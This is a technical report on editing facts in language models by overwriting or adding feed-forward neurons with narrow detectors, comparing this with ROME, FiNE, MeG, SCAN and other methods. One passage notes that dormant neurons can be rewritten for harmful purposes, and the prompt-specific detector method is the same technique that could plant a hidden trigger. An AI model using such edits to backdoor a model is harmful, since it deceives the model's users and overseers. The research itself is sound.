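Before a feed-forward block reads the residual stream, a normalization step brings every input to the same length and then applies a learned scaling. If we undo the learned scaling, each input becomes a vector of length 1. Let t be this vector for the recorded prompt and z the vector for any other input. With an optional centring term left out, the detector computes

reading = α (z·t − 1 + θ)

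The dot product z·t is the cosine similarity of the two inputs, θ is a small margin and α is a gain. Sutton and colleagues set θ to 0.005 and α to 50/θ, which is 10,000. An exact match gives 10,000 × 0.005 = 50, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 10,000 × (−0.1 + 0.005) = −950.

| Cosine similarity to the recorded input | Reading | Activation with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact match) | 50 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 40 | 40 |
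| 0.996 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −950 | 0 |

The neuron fires only on inputs within about 5.7 degrees of the recorded one, and it fires weakly near that limit. At a cosine of 0.996, it fires at a fifth of its full strength, which may be too little to change the answer.

With GELU or SiLU, the neuron is never exactly off, but this hardly matters because the gain is so large. Only inputs with a cosine similarity between 0.994 and 0.995 give pre-activations between −10 and 0, and below −10 the output is negligible.

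A detector of this kind is an ordinary neuron with unusually large weights. For example, in three dimensions, if the recorded input is t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the incoming weights are 10,000 times t, or (6000, 8000, 0), and the bias is −9,950. The recorded input gives 3,600 + 6,400 − 9,950 = 50. The input (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has a cosine of 0.96 with t, gives 4,800 + 4,800 − 9,950 = −350. In a real model, the editor also divides the weights by the learned scaling so that the two cancel.

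### Models without biases

Without the bias of −9,950, an input with a cosine of 0.9 would give a reading of 9,000 instead of −950, and the neuron would fire on about half of all directions. Llama models have no biases in their feed-forward blocks, so Sutton and colleagues build a substitute from the input.

They look for a direction s whose dot product with the input barely changes from one text to another. For example, if the third entry of z were always close to 0.5, the direction (0, 0, 2) would always give a value close to 1. To find such a direction, they record 10,000 inputs from about 20 Wikipedia texts and calculate the s that makes z·s vary least while keeping its average at 1:

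s = C⁻¹μ / (μ·C⁻¹μ)

Here μ is the average of the recorded inputs and C is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary around the average. The detector's incoming weights, before the correction for the learned scaling, are then

w = α [t − (1 − θ) s / (t·s)]

An exact match still gives 50. For any other input, the cutoff depends on how close the substitute, z·s, stays to its value for the recorded prompt. If z·s is 1% lower, the neuron fires at a cosine of about 0.985 instead of 0.995. If it is 1% higher, the cutoff rises above 1 and the neuron can't fire on that input. In layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, Sutton and colleagues checked the dot product on 10,000 other Wikipedia prompts and found it close to constant. Using more texts to calculate s reduced the spread only up to a point, and they treat the remaining error as negligible. But a 1% drop triples the permitted gap from an exact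 match, so an editor working on a model without biases should measure how often the finished detector fires instead of relying on the nominal threshold.

### Finding what the neuron should write

The outgoing vector v has no simple formula, because later layers transform whatever the neuron adds. Sutton and colleagues freeze all the other weights and adjust v by gradient descent to reduce

−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) + γ |v|² / |v_old|²

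The first term falls as the model gives a higher probability to each token yᵢ of the corrected answer. The second penalizes vectors that are long compared with the old neuron's outgoing vector, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the activation is 50 on the recorded prompt, v needs a length of only 0.2 to produce a change of length 10 in the stream.

The neuron fires at the last token of the prompt, but the answer may contain several tokens. Attention in later layers can carry the neuron's output to the tokens that follow. No attention follows an edit in the last layer, so the edit can directly change only the first token of the answer. The rest depends on how the model continues from that token. This is one reason to put the edit in an earlier layer.

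### The extra factor in gated neurons

In a gated block, Sutton and colleagues put the detector into the gate weights and leave the old "up" weights in place. When the gate is closed, the activation is close to zero regardless of the "up" weights, so selectivity depends mainly on the gate.

On the recorded prompt, the old "up" weights determine how strongly the neuron acts. An "up" reading of 0.4 gives an activation of 50 × 0.4 = 20. A reading of −0.4 gives −20, and gradient descent can compensate by reversing the outgoing vector. A reading of 0.001 gives an activation of only 0.05, so the outgoing vector would have to be 400 times as long as at 0.4, which conflicts with the length penalty. If the reading is exactly zero, no outgoing vector could make the correction.

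An editor could avoid this by also overwriting the "up" weights, for example with a copy of t scaled so that the recorded prompt gives a reading of 1. Sutton and colleagues leave the "up" weights unchanged and edit only one row of one matrix and one column of another. They also apply the method to Mamba, a model that replaces attention with a running memory of the text. In Mamba's blocks, this memory takes the place of the "up" reading.

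### Intrinsic dimension and the selectivity theorem

A detector is selective if few other inputs come within 5.7 degrees of the recorded one. That depends on how widely the model spreads its inputs over the available directions. Sutton and colleagues measure the spread by drawing two inputs, x and y, at random and asking how often they are similar:

n(δ) = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ δ)

This is the intrinsic dimension, n, at threshold δ. For vectors of length 1, (x − y)·y is the cosine similarity minus 1, so n is large when similar pairs are rare. If one pair in 1,024 (2^10) passes the threshold, n is 10 − 1 = 9. If one pair in two million passes, n is about 20. Subtracting 1 makes the intrinsic dimension exactly d at δ = 0 for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball.

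The theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that the detector fires on a randomly drawn input:

P(detector fires) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2), where n is measured at δ = 2θ(θ − 2)

With θ = 0.005, δ is about −0.02, so a pair counts as similar if its cosine is at least 0.98. The proof starts with two inputs on which the detector fires. Both lie within 5.7 degrees of t, so they lie within 11.5 degrees of each other and their cosine is at least 0.98. The probability that the detector fires on both of two independent inputs is the square of the probability that it fires on one. This square can't exceed the probability that two random inputs are that similar, which by definition is 2^(−(1 + n)). Taking the square root gives the theorem.

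With an intrinsic dimension of 20, the limit is 2^(−10.5), or about 0.0007. With 40, it is 2^(−20.5), or about 0.0000007. In real models, the intrinsic dimension is far below the dimension of the residual stream. In layer 18 of GPT-J, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, Sutton and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 16.7 after recentring the inputs to raise it, which gives a limit of about 0.0022.

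The limit is a worst case, and actual rates may be much lower. However, it applies only to the average rate over whatever texts the editor draws from. A detector for the X-Faktor prompt could stay within the limit on Wikipedia and still fire on every similar sentence about another talent show, because such sentences make up a tiny share of Wikipedia. The limit also grows with the number of edits. For 1,000 detectors in a layer with an intrinsic dimension of 20, the limit on the probability that at least one fires is about 0.7, compared with 0.0007 for a dimension of 40.

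### Results by layer depth

Sutton and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. They drew 1,000 errors each from Multi-CounterFact, a dataset of short statements to complete, and ZsRE, a dataset of questions. They inserted the corrections one at a time, at every fourth layer. Since the choice of neuron depends only on the weights, all the edits to a given layer overwrote the same neuron.

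They counted any answer that differed from the dataset's as an error, even if it was true. For example, Llama 3 continued "Louane, a native" with "of Normandy, France", which fits the sentence, but the dataset expected "French". They counted an edit as successful if the model's reply began with the first token of the expected answer and contained the whole answer within a text of at most 50 tokens. The edited GPT-J's reply, "Hungarian, but the music was in English", met this standard because the words after "Hungarian" were not checked.

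Edits worked best about halfway through the models. In early layers, gradient descent less often found an output vector that produced the right answer. The intrinsic dimension was also lower, so detectors were less selective. One likely reason is that the stream at "was" contains less information about the rest of the prompt in these layers, so many sentences ending in "was" produce similar vectors. From the middle onwards, almost no other prompt from the same dataset activated a detector.

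Results were similar on other kinds of text. Sutton and colleagues built detectors for 1,000 Multi-CounterFact errors and tested them on texts from Pile-10k. No detector in layer 21 of Llama 3 fired on any of the 9,710 texts tested, and none in layer 18 of GPT-J fired on any of 8,640. In layer 33 of Mamba, each detector fired on 1.6 of every 10,000 texts on average.

These results count against using dead neurons for edits, because OPT has many of them only in its early layers. In the middle layers, where edits work best, the share that Singh and Sajjad counted in OPT-6.7B is only about 40 neurons per block, and the gated models they examined may have none there.

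Such an edit requires no special equipment. All three models fit on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and testing an edit took 20 to 30 seconds. This ease is also a security concern. Microsoft researchers report in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that a few dormant neurons in a language model can be rewritten for harmful purposes, and they recommend auditing weights before deployment and monitoring later changes.

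### The cost of the overwritten neuron

An edit can harm the model if the detector fires on the wrong input or if the model needs the neuron that the edit replaced. Sutton and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing each edited model with a version in which they only set the old neuron to zero.

To measure the harm, they had the original model continue other prompts from the same dataset, each to a length of 50 tokens, and calculated both models' perplexity on the resulting text. The perplexity ratio is the edited model's perplexity divided by the original's, so 1 means no change. The average ratio was 1.0007 for edits in layer 17 of Llama 3 and 1.0008 for edits in layer 18 of GPT-J.

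In the later layers, most of this small excess came from losing the old neuron, so the neuron with the smallest incoming weights was not completely spare. In early layers, the excess came mainly from the edit itself, most clearly in Mamba, where the intrinsic dimension was low and the detectors fired more often.

The perplexity ratio may have shown a loss because it is a sensitive measure. If the original model had sampled the whole text, the average logarithm of the ratio would be the KL divergence per token between the two models. Here the original model wrote most of the text, so the ratio should rise when the edited model's probabilities differ from the original's, even if the edited model is no worse at predicting human writing. A ratio of 1.0008 corresponds to a divergence of roughly 0.0008 per token.

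For layer 18 of GPT-J, Sutton and colleagues measured perplexity on real text (all of Pile-10k) for the original model, the model with the neuron set to zero, and three edited models. All five had a perplexity of 18.5724, so the neuron was spare by this test, although removing it slightly changed the model's predictions elsewhere.

The benchmark results are less informative. Accuracy on a small set of science questions fell from 48.90% to 48.44% in the four altered models, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, rose from 12.56% to 12.6%. Scores on three other tests did not change. GPT-J does little better than guessing on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, and it solved only 3% of the school mathematics problems in one of the unchanged tests, so it had little ability to lose on either.

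All of this evidence concerns the loss of one neuron. Each further edit in the same layer would have to overwrite the next smallest neuron, and the pruning experiments of Siam and colleagues suggest that these losses eventually add up. Sutton and colleagues did not measure how quickly the damage grows for edits made in place.

### A better way to choose the neuron

Sutton and colleagues chose the neuron by its L1 norm because it takes little compute, and they note that other pruning methods could be used instead. A small norm is weak evidence that a neuron does nothing. In GPT-J, a neuron whose incoming weights are all close to zero passes a value close to its bias to GELU. If the bias is 0.5, the activation is about 0.35 on every token, so the neuron adds nearly the same vector each time. An editor could preserve most of this effect by adding that vector to the block's output bias before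 overwriting the neuron.

In a gated model, the rule selects a neuron by its gate weights alone, so it may pick one whose "up" and outgoing weights make its contribution large.

A more careful editor could use the norm only to draw up a shortlist, such as the 100 neurons with the smallest norms in a block. The editor could then set each neuron's activation to zero in turn, measure the KL divergence from the original model's output on varied text and on the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and overwrite the neuron whose removal changes the output least. This takes 100 ablations instead of the 16,384 needed to test every neuron in one of GPT-J's blocks.

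### Does weight decay make dead neurons small?

The smallest neurons may be dead, because weight decay keeps shrinking a dead ReLU neuron's weights and no gradient restores them. Each step of AdamW, a common optimizer, multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. *Spec2Weights* (2026) shows that the neuron stays dead on the training inputs if its bias shrinks by the same factor. Given enough steps, its weights should become tiny.

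The same thing has happened to input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter a model. If a token never appears in the training text, its input vector gets no gradient. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* that 251 tokens in OLMoE-1B-7B had vectors shorter than 10⁻⁶. None of these tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. All but one of their vectors were between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹² long, about what the decay over the whole training run would produce. The vectors of tokens that did appear were between 0.11 and 0.60 long.

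Liu and colleagues also surveyed 291 published models. In 101 of them, the input and output share one table of token vectors, so even a token that never appears gets a gradient from the output side. None of these models had near-zero vectors for tokens that ordinary text can produce, whereas 67 of the 190 models with separate tables did. This supports the explanation that decay shrinks weights that get no gradient.

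For neurons, the link between disuse and small weights remains a conjecture. An unseen token gets no gradient throughout training, while a neuron may die late and shrink only a little. In a model with SiLU or GELU, a quiet neuron still gets a weak gradient, which may offset the weight decay. Earlier work on ReLU networks supports part of the argument. *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018) found that rarely active neurons, L2 regularization and the Adam optimizer together drive weights to zero, but its experiments used small image datasets. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) argues theoretically that weight decay favours networks with fewer active connections between neurons. Neither paper compares the weights of dead and living neurons in a language model.

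If rare activity is enough to shrink a neuron's weights, an editor who picks the neurons with the smallest weights may overwrite useful detectors for rare words. Small updates during training are also an unreliable sign of low activity. Dewulf and colleagues found that neurons with very small updates usually had small activations, but a noticeable share of such neurons in Rnj-1's later layers had large ones.

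The tests by Sutton and colleagues are indirect evidence against the link between dead neurons and small weights in the layers that matter most for editing. If decay had shrunk all of a neuron's weights to around 10⁻¹², removing the neuron would have had no measurable effect. Removing the smallest neuron in the later layers did have a measurable effect, so that neuron was probably not a dead one whose weights had decayed. Anyone can download OPT's weights, so it would be easy to test the link directly by comparing the norms of neurons that never fire with those of their neighbours.

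### Selectivity and generality

Even a perfectly selective edit can be of little use if it corrects only one wording. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, set out three common measures of an edit:

- edit success, the share of corrected prompts that now get the intended answer
- locality, the share of unrelated prompts whose answer stays the same
- generalization, the share of paraphrases that get the intended answer

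Locality measures what this report calls selectivity. Generalization measures part of generality, which also includes inferring the consequences of a correction. After the X-Faktor edit, a model with good generality would answer "Hungarian" when asked "What language do they speak on X-Faktor?" It might also infer that a contestant who speaks no Hungarian would need an interpreter.

Sutton and colleagues designed their edits to change the response to a single prompt and did not measure generalization. The cutoff of 0.995 allows little generalization. Even the same question may produce an input outside the cutoff if it follows a different introduction, because attention brings information from the introduction into the stream.

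Lowering the cutoff would admit more paraphrases but weaken the guarantee against false firing. With a margin of 0.05 instead of 0.005, the detector fires at a cosine of 0.95. For inputs drawn from the two error datasets, Sutton and colleagues calculated that the larger margin raises the theorem's limit on false firing to about 10% or more in most layers of most models. With the smaller margin, the limit was close to zero in the middle and later layers.

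A more basic obstacle is that prompts with similar wording are often closer together inside a model than prompts with the same meaning. Rizwan and colleagues found this in T5-small, GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" may be closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to its own paraphrase, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". If the cosine similarity to the Pittsburgh prompt is 0.97 for the Portsmouth prompt and 0.90 for the paraphrase, any cutoff low enough to admit the paraphrase also admits the Portsmouth prompt.

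Instead of pointing the incoming weights at the recorded prompt, an editor could train them to separate several paraphrases of it from several similar but unrelated prompts. Because the stream has thousands of dimensions, some set of weights will usually separate a few dozen examples, but it may fail on new ones. Rizwan and colleagues met a similar problem when setting their thresholds, even after training a small network to bring paraphrases closer together. New paraphrases were typically further from the edited prompt than those used in training, and new unrelated prompts were typically closer.

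The remaining option within this method is to give each known rewording its own detector. Ten rewordings would then use ten neurons, and the model would lose whatever those neurons did before.

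## Is it better to overwrite a spare neuron, add a new one or edit a working one?

Instead of overwriting a neuron, an editor can add a new one to the block or change neurons that already do useful work. Adding is the closer alternative, because the new neuron can use the same detector. Suppose the old neuron has activation aᵢ and outgoing vector vᵢ, and the correction has activation a and outgoing vector v. The two edits change the block's output y as follows:

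- overwriting: y − aᵢvᵢ + av
- adding: y + av

Overwriting a spare neuron differs from adding a new one only in that the model loses the old neuron's contribution. Adding is therefore safer whenever the model's size can change, and overwriting is worth considering mainly when it can't. Edits to working neurons tend to carry over better to reworded inputs, but they also affect many unrelated inputs.

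### Adding a neuron for each mistake

Transformer-Patcher, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a new neuron for each mistake and adds it to the last feed-forward block, leaving the original weights unchanged. An edit in the last block can't directly affect later tokens, so an answer with several wrong tokens may need several neurons.

An added neuron sometimes works better in an earlier block than in the last one. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, added one neuron at different depths and found that edit success varied widely. They chose layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 of 32 in Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The larger models had more layers where the added neuron worked well.

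Sutton and colleagues, who devised the in-place method, also put their detectors into a separate block that adds its output to the residual stream, and tested it with 1,000 and 4,000 corrections at once. In GPT-J, a plain neuron has 8,193 weights (4,096 incoming, one bias and 4,096 outgoing), so 4,000 corrections add about 33 million weights, or 0.5% of the model. The extra storage is therefore minor, but false firing could be a bigger problem. With an intrinsic dimension of 40, the theorem limits the chance that any of 4,000 detectors fires on a random input to 0.27%. With the dimension of 16.7 measured in layer 18 of GPT-J, the combined limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

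Methods that store new weights and select among them for each input can also become less effective as the store grows. Wan and colleagues tested one such method, SCEN, on Phi-2. It corrected 97% of prompts after 1,024 edits but only 79% after 2,048, and they stopped there because its memory and computing needs grew too quickly.

### One neuron with generated weights

Wan and colleagues' method, MeG, adds a single neuron and gives it new weights for each question, so that one neuron can handle any number of corrections. They first train a separate neuron for every correction, with the language model frozen. They then train a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images from text, to produce the right neuron from the question. When a user asks about an edited fact, the diffusion model generates a neuron and the language model answers with that neuron in place.

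MeG uses a small "familiarity network" to determine whether a question needs a correction. Wan and colleagues give each edited question a random label from 0 to 9 and train the network to memorize the labels. Its predictions become confident for the questions it was trained on, and often for their rewordings, but stay uncertain for others. If it gives one label a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly, the entropy of its output is about 0.08. If all ten labels are equally likely, the entropy is 2.3. With a threshold of 0.1, MeG generates a neuron for the confident output and sets the neuron's weights to zero for the uncertain one.

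The table gives results for 10,000 corrections in Llama 3 8B on ZsRE questions. MALMEN trains a second network to predict weight changes, and MEMIT changes existing weights in several layers.

| Method | Corrected prompts | Rewordings | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeG | 98.9% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| MALMEN | 87.2% | 58.0% | 44.7% |
| MEMIT | 75.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| Fine-tuning one block | 100% | 54.4% | 13.5% |

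MeG's main advantage is that it changes fewer unrelated answers, and much of this comes from the familiarity network. In Phi-2, MeG preserved 91% of unrelated answers after 10,000 corrections, compared with 49% without the network. Success on rewordings declines as the number of corrections grows, falling in Llama 3 from 81% with 1,024 corrections to 61% with 10,000.

The description "one neuron" is somewhat misleading, because the diffusion model stores the corrections and the neuron applies them one at a time. For Llama 3, 10,000 trained neurons would contain about 82 million numbers, while the standard version of the diffusion model has about 130 million parameters, so MeG saves no storage at this scale. Training MeG on 10,000 corrections for Phi-2 took 12.8 hours, including 1.2 hours to fit the individual neurons, or about 0.4 seconds each. Generating a neuron added about 0.03 seconds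 to each answer.

Wan and colleagues also tested how much text a model can learn to produce through one added neuron. They used 100 questions with answers of about 100 tokens, and trained only the weights of that neuron to make the model produce such an answer. The outputs scored 98.6 out of 100 on a measure of similarity in meaning for Phi-2, and 100 for both GPT-J and Llama 3.

One neuron could plausibly hold enough information to produce a 100-token answer. The neuron for Llama 3 has 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each, while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 amount to about 1,700 bits. The model can also already write fluent sentences, so the neuron doesn't have to supply everything in the answer. But the test covered only questions used in training. It showed that one neuron can trigger a long answer, but gave little evidence of how many separate facts a neuron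 with fixed weights can hold.

### ROME and the rank-one update

The best-known way to edit working neurons is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. It changes the outgoing weights of every neuron in one block. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the outgoing vectors, so that a block with activations a outputs Va. Let k be the activations at the last token of the subject's name, and let m be an output that makes the model give the new answer. Gradient descent finds m, and the edited matrix is then

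V′ = V + (m − Vk) uᵀ / (u·k), where u = C⁻¹k

The matrix C is the average of aaᵀ over a sample of ordinary text. It steers the change away from activation patterns common in that text.

For the edited prompt, V′k equals m, so the output changes by m − Vk. For any other activations a, the output changes by (u·a)/(u·k) times that vector. For example, if C is the identity matrix and k = (3, 4), an input with a = (4, 3) gets 24/25, or 96%, of the full change, and one with a = (1, 0) gets 12%. The change is zero only if u·a is zero, so ROME affects almost every input at least slightly. A detector built with ReLU, by contrast, outputs exactly zero below its cutoff.

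These small effects add up. If each edit changes the output for an unrelated input by 1% of a full correction, then 1,000 changes in random directions total about √1000 × 1%, or 32%, of a full correction. If the changes all point the same way, they total ten full corrections.

A single ROME edit can damage other facts about the same subject. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ROME to change the actress Jean Smart's occupation to "cello teacher" in LLaMA-2. The edited model then gave her birthplace as Hradec Kralove in the Czech Republic instead of Seattle. Pan and colleagues attribute such errors to an edit that depends too much on the subject and too little on what the prompt asks about it.

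Before applying the update, a later method called AlphaEdit removes the part that would affect a large sample of unrelated text. This makes u·a close to zero for inputs similar to that sample, but gives less protection to inputs unlike it.

### Editing fewer working neurons

Pan and colleagues developed FiNE, which changes about 20 neurons per fact. It ranks neurons by their activation at the prompt's last token multiplied by the score their outgoing vectors give the old answer. FiNE then adds a trained vector to the outgoing weights of the top-ranked neurons and leaves their incoming weights unchanged. It skips the last few layers because editing them made the model's text much more repetitive.

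In LLaMA-2-7B, FiNE left 93% of other facts about the same subject unchanged, compared with 49% for ROME. But FiNE edits neurons that other facts probably share. To change the nationality of Pooja Hegde, an Indian actress, FiNE selected a GPT-J neuron that promotes "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai". Editing this neuron could affect the model's statements about many other Indian people. The tests would rarely have detected this, since at most 0.9% of the prompts for checking unrelated facts involved a different subject.

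*Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts AlphaEdit's update to selected neurons. Its method, NMKE, scores each neuron by amplifying its contribution and measuring how much the log-probability of the answer rises. It selects "general" neurons, which help with many prompts, and "specific" neurons, which help strongly with at least one. The spread of the scores determines how many of each it selects.

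NMKE is sparse only compared with methods that change every neuron in a block. In one experiment, it selected 30–40% of neurons as general and 20–30% as specific. Even if the two groups overlapped completely, that would be at least 4,300 of the 14,336 neurons in each edited block of Llama 3 8B. The general neurons are not spare either. In LLaMA-2-7B, ablating the ten most influential ones reduced accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.2%.

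*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits transcoders, which are separate modules trained to imitate feed-forward blocks using features that are mostly inactive. It traces which features contributed to the old answer and selects those active at the last token of the subject's name. It then trains new outgoing vectors for these features and adds the difference between the edited and original transcoder outputs to the residual stream.

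SCAN applies an edit only if a new prompt selects features similar to the edit's. It measures overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. If an edit has eight features, a prompt has six and they share four, the overlap is 4/10. In Qwen3-8B, the average overlap was 0.59 between an edited prompt and its rewording and 0.16 between an edited prompt and an unrelated one. This trigger separates rewordings from unrelated prompts well, but it requires tracing features for each new prompt, which takes much more computation than the dot product in a detector neuron.

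However, the unrelated prompts in this test came from CounterFact and had different subjects, so features tied to a person's name can separate them easily. Questions about other facts about the same person, which Pan and colleagues mostly used, would be a harder test for SCAN. FiNE has the opposite problem, since its neurons relate to the answer and its tests rarely changed the subject. High scores for leaving unrelated facts alone are therefore not comparable between these studies.

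### Rewordings and consequences

A narrow trigger can miss most rewordings of an edited prompt. GRACE, a 2023 method, stores the internal vector of each edited prompt and changes the model's internal state when a new vector comes close enough, much as a detector neuron does. *SCAN* reports that after 1,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE corrected every edited prompt and preserved 99.8% of unrelated answers, but corrected only 1% of rewordings. AlphaEdit corrected 40% of rewordings and preserved 46% of unrelated answers. SCAN's own method corrected 87% of rewordings and preserved 95% of unrelated answers, so the trade-off between catching rewordings and preserving other answers depends partly on how well the trigger recognizes a fact.

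Getting the consequences of an edited fact right is even harder. The table gives accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B after single edits in tests by Pan and colleagues. "Alias" means another name for the subject, "logical consequences" are related statements that should change with the fact, and "reasoning" covers questions that require combining the fact with others. IKE, the last method, changes no weights and puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt.

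| Test | Before editing | ROME | FiNE | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 27.0% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Alias | 27.8% | 72.2% | 89.8% | 99.1% |
| Logical consequences | 26.1% | 25.8% | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Reasoning | 26.2% | 35.1% | 41.5% | 71.2% |

Neither ROME nor FiNE had a clear effect on the model's answers about the logical consequences of an edit. Both change the model's answer without updating related facts stored separately. Using more neurons for each FiNE edit generally improved performance on aliases and consequences, but also changed slightly more unrelated facts.

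*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) also compared weight edits with a simple retrieval system that stores corrections as text, finds the relevant one and adds it to the prompt. On ZsRE questions, after a full sequence of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval gave the right answer to 76% of reworded questions and 46% of questions about an edit's consequences. AlphaEdit scored 56% and 9%, and GRACE scored 3% on both. An editor who can control the prompt may therefore have no reason to change a neuron to correct an ordinary fact.

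MeG was better at answering questions that combine several facts than the weight edits that Wan and colleagues tested. With 1,024 edited cases in Phi-2, it got 41% right, compared with 6% for MALMEN and 0.1% for MEMIT. But Wan and colleagues trained MeG's text encoder on about 2,000 other cases to match such questions to the facts behind them. Much of MeG's advantage probably comes from this matching rather than from the added neuron.

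An edit that changes the first token of an answer may also fail in models that reason before answering, because the model can reconsider. He et al. edited a version of Llama trained for reasoning so that it would name Dagobert, a deliberately false answer, as the father of Eteocles. The model began with "Dagobert", rejected the name while reasoning and settled on Clovis I. A single-prompt detector could fail in the same way, since it fires at the end of the prompt and may not fire again during the reasoning.

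### Long sequences of edits

Many methods that reliably correct one fact break down when used repeatedly. The table gives the share of edited ZsRE prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly after sequences of edits, as reported in *Edit Less, Achieve More*.

| Number of edits | ROME | AlphaEdit | NMKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 93% | 95% |
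| 2,000 | 1% | 32% | 94% |

AlphaEdit is slightly better than NMKE for ten edits, so NMKE's restricted update helps only once many edits accumulate. After 2,000 edits, a model edited with NMKE still answered 85% of rewordings correctly and preserved 71% of unrelated answers. On CounterFact, the figures were 67% and 38%. NMKE took about 30 seconds per edit, compared with 22 for AlphaEdit.

Editing can also destroy a model's general abilities. After 1,500 edits with AlphaEdit, the model solved no problems on two standard tests, one of school mathematics and one of programming. NMKE largely preserved these abilities. SCAN kept general performance roughly stable on six benchmarks through 3,000 edits. This is less surprising because its edits stay outside the model's weights and act only when triggered.

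He and colleagues found that ROME also collapsed early in a reasoning model. The model solved 53% of problems on a set of mathematics benchmarks before editing, 51% after ten ROME edits and none after 100. With AlphaEdit, the score was still 53% after 100 edits, but that is far fewer edits than it took for AlphaEdit to fail in the NMKE experiments.

Some published success rates are too optimistic because of how researchers score the answers. Under "teacher forcing", the test supplies the correct preceding tokens of an answer and checks whether the model predicts the next one. In normal use, one wrong token can make the rest of the answer wrong. Wan and colleagues found that after 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, 55% of unrelated predictions were unchanged with teacher forcing, but only 11% of answers were unchanged when the model wrote them itself.

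Edits with narrow detectors should interfere with each other less, because each detector doesn't activate on the other edits' prompts. Results from GRACE support this. In the reasoning model, it corrected 31% of ZsRE prompts when He and colleagues made each edit separately and 38% when they made 100 in sequence. Overwritten neurons could be similarly stable, but the model would also lose the original neurons.

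### Does the edit have to go where the fact is stored?

ROME's designers located facts with causal tracing. This method corrupts the subject's representation, then restores the model's internal states one at a time to see which bring back the right answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the results barely predict which feed-forward layer is best to edit. This is possible because every layer writes to the same residual stream, so a layer that does not store a fact can still add a vector that overrides it.

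Pan and colleagues agree with this criticism of causal tracing. When they removed ROME's localization step, edit success in Llama 3 8B fell only from 99.4% to 96.1%, and the share of other facts left unchanged rose from 42% to 56%. But they argue that choosing individual neurons is more informative than choosing a layer. They tested this by applying FiNE to random neurons instead of the highest-scoring ones.

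In Llama 3, editing random neurons corrected 100% of the edited prompts, as did editing the chosen ones. In GPT-J, using random neurons lowered success from 99.8% to 85.6%. The choice of neurons mattered more for generalization. With random neurons, accuracy on aliases fell from 90% to 79% in Llama 3 and from 91% to 61% in GPT-J. An editor can often force a new answer from neurons that had nothing to do with the old one, but the correction generalizes better when the edited neurons helped produce the old answer.

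Depth also affected generality more than success on the edited prompts. When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to one layer of LLaMA-2, it corrected at least 99% of edited prompts at each of the five depths tested, but accuracy on aliases rose from 74% in layer 5 to 87% in layer 20.

Overwriting a neuron gives it a new detector and a new output, so how broadly the edit generalizes depends mostly on which inputs activate the detector.

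### When overwriting makes sense

The routes differ greatly in how much of the model they change. The table uses GPT-J, whose feed-forward blocks have 16,384 neurons each.

| Route | Weights per correction | Inputs affected | Main limit on the number of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite one neuron | 8,193 changed | Close matches to the prompt, and inputs that used the old neuron | Supply of spare neurons |
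| Add one neuron | 8,193 added | Close matches to the prompt | Storage, running time and false firing |
| Edit about 20 neurons (FiNE) | About 82,000 changed | Any input that activates one of them | Overlap between facts |
| Edit a whole matrix (ROME) | 67 million changed | Almost all inputs, most of them slightly | Accumulated interference |

The main advantage of overwriting a spare neuron is compatibility. The edited model has the same size and structure as the original, so it runs on the same software. Many programs expect every feed-forward block to have the same number of neurons, and specialized hardware may be built around that number. The edit is also easy to describe, and the editor can reverse it by saving the old neuron's weights and restoring them later. Unlike ROME, overwriting limits the change to one neuron that is silent, or nearly so, on most inputs.

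But the supply of spare neurons is limited and uncertain. Storing 4,000 corrections in one GPT-J block would replace 24% of its neurons. Spreading them over eight blocks would replace about 3% of the neurons in each, though some of those blocks would be further from the best depth. An editor also has to test what the model loses with each replacement.

Adding neurons avoids both problems and barely enlarges the model, even if the software requires every block to have the same number of neurons. The editor could add one neuron to each of the 32 blocks of Llama 3 8B and set the outgoing weights of the 31 unused ones to zero, which would add about 393,000 weights, or 0.005% of the model. If the hardware works best with multiples of 128, adding 128 neurons to every block would enlarge the model by about 0.6% and leave room for 4,096 corrections in total. Overwriting therefore has no clear advantage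 for someone who can change the model's configuration.

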